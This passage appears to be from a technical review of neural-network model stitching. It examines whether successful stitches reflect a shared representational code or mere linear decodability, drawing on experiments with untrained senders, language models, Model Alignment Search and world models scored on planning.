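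Stitching had suggested that robust networks, which learn from images deliberately altered to fool them, were functionally similar to ordinary networks. The procedure with synthetic images revealed clear differences, and two robust networks agreed with each other more than any other pair did. Some of the similarity that ordinary stitching measures is therefore only agreement on the images used to train the connector.

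No single objective was best in every case. Direct matching usually gave the lowest agreement. Training on output probabilities gave high agreement in transformers, but the resulting connectors exploited telltale pixels more. In a larger vision transformer, training on output probabilities with synthetic images failed even when the sender and receiver were the same network, although the identity map would have been a perfect solution. Here too, then, low agreement can result from a failure of training. For engineers who want to combine networks, the connector's effect on later layers also matters, and *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) introduces a training method that takes it into account.

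### Could a random sender match the receiver too?

Defenders of the decodability explanation can reply that a wide enough random sender would also fit the receiver's activations. Direct matching fits a separate regression for each of the receiver's channels. With a random sender, these are random-features regressions, so the kernel guarantees apply. This reply has stronger theoretical support at some depths than at others.

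The number of weights in the connector cannot explain the close fits in ordinary networks. In the last stage of a ResNet-20, each output channel of the connector has 65 weights, including the offset, while 50,000 images on an 8-by-8 grid give 3.2 million equations. A close fit must therefore reflect a regularity in the activations, but that regularity could come from the images, since both networks compute their activations from the same pixels.

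It is quite plausible that a random sender would succeed at the first layers, where each channel is a simple function of a small patch. A 3-by-3 colour patch contains only 27 numbers. For a layer of 64 random channels, the step formula for random features predicts that the layer explains about 73% of the variance of a single ReLU unit, and probably more for real patches, because neighbouring pixels are similar. At late layers, a random sender should succeed to the extent that it makes the categories decodable, so it should do well on digits and badly on ImageNet. At middle layers, the receiver's channels are complicated functions of large patches, and the width that a random layer would need grows as a power of the effective dimension. A good direct match at these layers is therefore the best evidence for a shared code.

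Methods that match layers with few or no paired examples also limit what a random sender could do. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) describes a method that works with 50 or fewer anchors (inputs whose activations are known in both networks). An unrestricted connector from a wide random layer would fit 50 pairs exactly and predict little about other inputs. The method instead uses the geometry of each representation to extend the matches to other inputs, then fits an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect the activations but cannot change the distances between them.

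*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) aligns two networks' activations without using pairs. With 1,024 images, the stitched image classifiers were in many cases about as accurate as those stitched with an orthogonal map fitted to all 1,024 pairs. The distances between images must therefore be similar in the two networks' activations. These distances may still partly reflect which photographs look alike, as they would in an untrained network.

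In a related control in *Model Stitching*, untrained senders mostly gave low accuracy with task-loss matching, except where both cuts were early. Both explanations predict this for photographs, because linear readouts from untrained layers classify them poorly. A control would have to keep decodability equal to separate the explanations.

An experimenter could compare an early block of a trained network with an untrained layer widened until its linear readout is just as accurate. (On CIFAR-10, matching a late block might take more random features than anyone could use.) The experimenter would fit a direct matching connector from each of these senders to the middle layers of a second trained network, using the same images and tuning the weight penalty separately for each sender, then measure *R²* and the stitched network's accuracy on new images. If the untrained sender did equally well, the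 success of direct matching would not be evidence for a shared code at those layers. If the trained sender did better despite having fewer channels, the two trained networks would have something in common beyond decodable categories.

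## Results that linear decodability alone does not explain

The published experiments with untrained senders do not control for decodability in this way, but they show where random layers can replace trained ones. How well a linear readout performs on the same untrained layers explains much of the pattern, except at the early cuts. Results on language models and on models that predict an environment are also hard to explain this way.

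### Stitching from untrained networks

Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained ResNet-18 to one trained on CIFAR-10, to check that the connector was not learning the task by itself. The penalty was low at early cuts and high at late ones, and an ImageNet network gave the same pattern. Smith and colleagues repeated the check with their coloured digits. (In the Digit images the background colour is random, and in the Correlated images each digit has its own colour.)

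| Untrained sender | Receiver's training images | Connector's images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Greyscale digits | Plain colour patches | 100% at every cut |
| ResNet-18 | Digit | Correlated | Better than the receiver uncut or stitched to itself |
| VGG19 | Digit | Correlated | Better than the receiver uncut or stitched to itself |
| ResNet-18 | Plain colour patches | Greyscale digits | Better than the receiver stitched to itself, worse than a sender trained on digits |
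| VGG19 | Digit | Digit | Accuracy falls with depth |

The untrained sender performs well whenever colour is enough to determine the answer, and a linear readout of an untrained ResNet-18 also classifies plain colours perfectly. When only shape determines the answer, the untrained VGG19 performs worse with depth, as readouts of untrained networks do on digits.

The second and third rows are a problem for using stitching to measure similarity, because an untrained network is a better sender for the Digit network than the Digit network itself. By the usual interpretation, the untrained network would be more similar to the Digit network than an exact copy is. Training on randomly coloured images probably made the Digit network's layers discard colour, which untrained layers still pass on.

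A smaller design similar to LeNet gave less consistent results. An untrained sender failed with the first set of random weights but succeeded with some others. This is unsurprising, because colour readouts of such networks also varied a good deal between sets of weights. Even a network trained on colour patches reached only 77% when Smith and colleagues joined it to a digit network after the first convolution, compared with 98% after the second and 88% for the receiver alone. Colour should be easy to decode after one convolution, so an accurate readout does not guarantee a good stitch. The position-wise connector and the short training (ten passes) may both have contributed.

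Smith and colleagues think the successes with untrained senders strengthen their argument. They describe the connector and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe", which can classify any sufficiently clustered activations.

Photographs are harder to classify from random features. On CIFAR-10, it took 256,000 random features to reach about 86% accuracy, and no layer of ResNet-18 has that many units. A linear readout of the late layers of an untrained ResNet-18 should therefore be poor, and stitching from those layers should fail, which is what happened.

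Stitching can fail at late layers even when the random layers preserve much of the information the task requires. Bansal and colleagues also froze the first layers of an untrained 164-layer network and trained all the later layers from scratch. This procedure could fail to distinguish the untrained network from a trained one, so the random layers must have kept much of that information, but in a form that a linear connector and a frozen receiver could not use.

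However, label decodability does not explain the low penalty at early cuts. A linear readout of an early random layer also classifies photographs poorly, yet stitching there worked.

### Early layers need the receiver's features

Trained senders raise the same problem. A linear readout of the first layer of a trained AlexNet classifies about 19% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrids, joined after that layer, classified about 57% correctly, the same as AlexNet itself. The connector can't be a new classifier, because no linear classifier is accurate on that layer's activations. The receiver's remaining layers must do most of the classification, so the connector must give them activations they can process.

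At early layers, the receiver's features must be linearly decodable from the sender's, at least in the directions that the later layers use. This is a much stronger requirement than decodable labels, because ten categories take up nine independent directions per image, while a layer with 64 channels may need 64 at every grid position.

A sender that meets this stronger requirement will also stitch well. The theorem in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* can be rearranged as

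√(stitched error) ≤ √(receiver's own error) + κ·√*D*

All errors here are mean squared errors. *D* is the mean squared distance that remains after the best linear map from the sender's activations to the receiver's usual ones. κ is the largest factor by which the receiver can amplify a change in its input. Suppose the receiver's own error is 0.04 and *D* is 0.01. With κ = 1, the stitched error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. With κ = 5, the limit is (0.2 + 0.5)² = 0.49, which is a weak guarantee, since giving each of ten categories a probability of 10% yields an error of 0.9.

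The bound may help explain the Pythia experiment, in which a linear map reproduced most of the variation in a language model's activations but ruined its answers. A small *D* does not help much if the later layers are very sensitive to the map's errors.

The theorem applies to any sender, trained or not, so it is important to know when random layers can make *D* small. In a residual network with 3×3 filters, each channel of the first convolution is a weighted sum of 27 pixel values, followed by a ReLU. A layer of 64 random filters spans all such sums, so a 1×1 connector could rebuild every trained filter exactly if there were no ReLU. With the ReLU, it can still do so approximately.

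After four more convolutions, a channel is no longer a simple function of the pixels it depends on, which now form an 11-by-11 patch with 363 values. The untrained network still has only 64 channels at each position, and there is no reason to expect them to contain the required functions.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the early layers of a trained network are similar to those of an untrained one under CKA, a measure that uses no trained connector. They concluded that early layers behave much like a random network. A low stitching penalty between two trained networks at an early layer is therefore unsurprising, and is weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

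Bansal and colleagues stitched senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images into a receiver trained on 10,000. The senders performed about equally well when stitched at the first few layers, but at the middle layers performance fell quickly as the sender's training set shrank.

Since only some layers seemed to need a lot of data, they predicted that one could train the others on 5,000 images, freeze them, and train the rest on the full set of 50,000. A network trained this way, with about half its layers frozen, came within two or three points of one trained normally. The decodability explanation is compatible with this result but would not have suggested the experiment.

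In the first half of the layers, the labels matter less than the images. Senders trained with 10% or even 50% of their labels replaced at random stitched well into an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at these depths, but a sender trained on entirely random labels did not. Some connection between labels and images seems necessary, but it can be noisy.

Defenders of the decodability explanation could broaden it to say that the receiver's features, rather than the labels, are linearly decodable from the sender. This would cover the early layers and probably the middle ones. But it comes close to saying that the two networks share a code, meaning that they represent the same features up to a linear change of coordinates. The two explanations differ only where random layers also make the receiver's features decodable. Random early layers do, so the broader explanation remains an alternative to a shared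 code there. The failure of untrained senders on photographs suggests that random middle layers do not.

Bansal and colleagues tried connectors with kernels from 1×1 to 9×9 and found that kernel size had almost no effect on the error. But both networks in that test were trained and already stitched well with a 1×1 connector, so there was little room for improvement. The published controls do not include larger kernels with an untrained sender. That test would show whether the untrained sender fails at middle layers because of its features or because a 1×1 connector cannot combine neighbouring positions.

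### More categories than units

The connector construction fails for some linear readouts of the sender when the receiver's layer has *m* units and the task has more than *m* + 1 categories, because those readouts have no matching connector.

A small example shows why. Let the receiver be a final classifier with two units and four categories, whose scores are *z1*, *z2*, −*z1* and −*z2*. The receiver's plane is then divided into four wedges, with categories 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order around the circle. Suppose the sender also has two units and maps all inputs of a category to one point, but in a different order:

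| Category | Sender's output | Wedge required in the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | *z1* is positive and larger in size than *z2* |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | *z2* is positive and larger in size than *z1* |
| 3 | (0, 1) | *z1* is negative and larger in size than *z2* |
| 4 | (0, −1) | *z2* is negative and larger in size than *z1* |

A linear readout of the sender classifies all four categories perfectly, but no linear connector, even one with an offset, can do so through this receiver. The sender's points for categories 1 and 2 have the same midpoint, (0, 0), as its points for categories 3 and 4, so the connector's outputs for the two pairs must also share a midpoint. If all four were classified correctly, *z1* + *z2* would have to be both positive and negative at that shared midpoint, because it is positive throughout the wedges for categories 1 and 2 and negative throughout the wedges for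 categories 3 and 4.

The stitch would work if the sender arranged the categories in the receiver's order. Success with many categories is therefore evidence about how the two networks arrange them, whereas success with few categories is not.

Language models are far into this regime. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, predicts the next token from a vector of 1,536 activations, with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. A full linear readout of that vector would have about 230 million weights, while a connector between two layers of that width has about 2.4 million. The receiver's output matrix fixes the rest of the readout, including which tokens have similar scores. If such a stitch predicts text as well as the receiver does, the sender's information about the next token must fit that matrix.

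One good reply is that a wide sender can escape the restriction. A linear map plus an offset can send the category centres anywhere as long as none is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. The four points in the example fail this condition because they lie in one plane, so a third sender unit would be enough if it moved one of them out of that plane. Exceeding the limit also does not guarantee failure, since clustered noise with a thousand categories stitched into ResNet-50 with 96.6% accuracy at a cut with only 512 channels. Another good reply is that many tests of language models use only a few of the possible outputs. A stitch that only has to separate toxic from harmless text, or pick one of four answers, falls under the easy case.

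### Stitching language models by swapping parts of their activations

*Model Alignment Search* (MAS) covers small sequence models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and it changes the stitching procedure to make success harder. In its version of ordinary stitching, the connector is trained to make the receiver reproduce the sender's outputs, and its matrix must have orthonormal rows, multiplied by a single scale factor. This rules out connectors that stretch some directions and shrink others. But a connector can still succeed by producing only a few activations that are sufficient for each behaviour, so its success does not show that the two networks do the task in the same way.

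MAS therefore moves only part of the activations:

1. For each network, learn a rotation of its activations (again with a scale factor) that puts the information relevant to the behaviour in one block of coordinates and everything else in the remaining ones.
2. Run network A on one input and network B on another.
3. Replace the block in B's rotated activations with the block from A, keep the rest of B's activations, and rotate back.
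4. Let B continue from there, and check whether it does what it would have done if only the transferred information had changed.

The rotations must work in both directions, as well as between two inputs to the same network.

In one test task, a network receives 1 to 20 tokens standing for objects, then a trigger token, and must produce one response token per object. Suppose A has received five objects and B two. If the block holds the count, B should produce five responses after the swap. In other versions, the correct number of responses is the count modulo 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. All the networks solved their tasks almost perfectly, but the swaps indicated that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task.

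MAS gives stronger evidence of a shared code than stitching does, but the evidence isn't conclusive. A connector that passes on only a final answer would have difficulty with MAS, because the receiving network has to combine the transferred count with its own remaining activations and continue the task. But the rotations are trained on examples of the desired behaviour, just as a task-trained connector is, and a count is probably easy to decode linearly. A successful swap could therefore join a direction that predicts the count in A to one that controls the count in B, without any deeper similarity between the networks.

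MAS compares copies of the larger model fine-tuned to be toxic or nontoxic and reports that its method can reveal misalignment in them. Toxicity is a coarse property, so this result provides little evidence about whether two language models share a code for the other things they represent.

### World models scored on planning

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) stitched such models in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* and scored them on planning. Planning requires much more than predicting a category, because the stitched network has to predict the next state in detail and then use that prediction as input for the following step.

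All their world models have the same design apart from the image encoder. The encoder, which is frozen, turns each camera image into one vector per patch. A six-layer transformer, the predictor, then predicts the next image's vectors from the planned actions and the vectors of earlier images. To choose actions, a planner simulates many candidate sequences and ranks them by how close their predicted final state is to the goal. The encoders include DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE (an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images).

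Li and colleagues used a two-layer nonlinear network to join the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. A second two-layer network, placed after the last frozen layer, mapped the result to the target encoder's vectors. The table shows the share of planning tasks that succeeded in two simple navigation environments.

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
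|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (uncut) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP | SigLIP (uncut) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MAE | MAE (uncut) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

They interpret the successes as evidence that strong world models have interchangeable parts. The PointMaze results only weakly support this, since even a model with an old convolutional encoder (ResNet) succeeded 76% of the time. In Wall, every hybrid did worse than the uncut network that supplied its last layers.

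Li and colleagues also report a retention score, the hybrid's success rate divided by the product of the two uncut networks' rates. In Wall, every uncut rate is below 1, so the product is smaller than either rate and inflates the score. The hybrid of SigLIP and MAE scores about 1.04 there, even though it succeeded less often than either network alone. All the success rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 trials each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

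MAE's own last three layers plan successfully from the activations of its early layers in 56% of cases (the paper's text gives 66%), so those activations contain at least some of the information needed for planning. Li and colleagues suggest that the complete failures occur because the early layers lack this information and a small connector cannot supply it. But the failures must come partly from the information's form, the training of the connectors, or errors that build up over several predicted steps. The category-decoding explanation does not predict the successes, because a network could not plan from a few categories alone.

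Decodability might still explain these results, because the environments are simple. The relevant state in a maze may be little more than a position, which is probably decodable from almost any rich representation of the image. The connectors are also nonlinear, and a transformer's layers add to their input instead of replacing it. Information from the first connector can therefore pass through the receiver's frozen layers to the second connector, which can decode it even if those layers contribute little. None of the eight stitched combinations that Li and colleagues report used an untrained predictor as the sender, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on what the first predictor learned.

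### What each theory predicts

Theoretical accounts of stitching agree more than their conclusions suggest. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* connects stitching to kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Its bound holds in only one direction, so a successful stitch does not prove alignment, as the paper notes. Smith and colleagues take the same position.

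Unlike the other theories, this one predicts that two networks with closely aligned activations at certain cuts must have similar errors, unless the receiver amplifies small differences. The prediction applies when the sender's design could learn anything that the connector and receiver compute together, because the stitched network then cannot beat the best network of the sender's design. This is true, for example, when the receiver has no more layers left than the sender's own network would have after the cut.

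Experiments by Bansal and colleagues are consistent with this. CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0, even though stitching the better sender to the weaker receiver improved the receiver.

Almudévar and Ortega define functional similarity by how much one network's activations add to the other's for predicting the labels, without reference to geometry. When only the permitted connectors are available, this quantity is the best stitched network's cross-entropy minus the receiver's own, or zero if the difference is negative. Two networks are similar only if this quantity is zero in both directions.

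The two-way requirement matters because a layer can always be stitched forward into the next one, using the layer itself as the connector, but the reverse may fail because the layer has discarded information. In the large comparison of image classifiers, the differences between the two directions clustered around zero, but many were large. The world models show the same asymmetry in Wall, where MAE worked as a receiver but not as a sender.

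Linear decodability could still explain stitching that works in both directions. For example, a trained digit classifier and a linear readout of a random layer might both be 98% accurate. If both networks are cut just before their final classifiers, the algebra for that cut guarantees a working connector in each direction, even though the random layer has learned nothing.

Almudévar and Ortega's more useful prediction is that if two networks are similar for a detailed task, they must also be similar for any coarser version of it. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 larger groups, using the same frozen networks for both tasks. Similarity was higher for the 20 groups than for the 100 categories, apart from rare exceptions that they attribute to training noise.

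Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, and networks that are similar for that task are similar for every other. An experimenter who suspects that a stitch works only because the labels are easy to decode could therefore test it with finer labels. The stitched autoencoders of Smith and colleagues would fail if the task were to reconstruct the input, because their decoder turns images of clothes into images of digits.

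MAS predicts a different kind of failure, in which two networks might solve the same task and stitch perfectly in both directions but break down when an experimenter exchanges one variable partway through the computation. The other theories do not cover activations that a stitch leaves unchanged, because ordinary stitching replaces all the activations.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is the broadest claim. It holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become larger and more capable. Unlike the decodability explanation, it predicts that the distances between inputs in the networks' representations should become more alike as networks improve, even when the networks process different kinds of data and nobody trains a connector. Smith and colleagues reject the hypothesis as an explanation of their own results, but they note that Huh and colleagues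 rely mainly on structural comparisons and use stitching only as supporting evidence. The experiments by Smith and colleagues therefore weaken the stitching evidence without testing the main claim.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test. For each state of the environment, they found its nearest neighbours in each network's activations and counted how many the two networks had in common. After one pass through the training data, the predictors usually agreed less than their frozen encoders did, but by the tenth pass they often agreed more, especially those with transformer encoders. The predictors therefore did not simply inherit their agreement from the encoders.

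Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Agreement did not increase steadily with longer training, and it seemed partly independent of how well the models planned. The models with a ResNet encoder never agreed closely with the others. They were also the weakest planners in four of the five environments, so the experiment cannot show whether their architecture or their limited capability kept them from converging.
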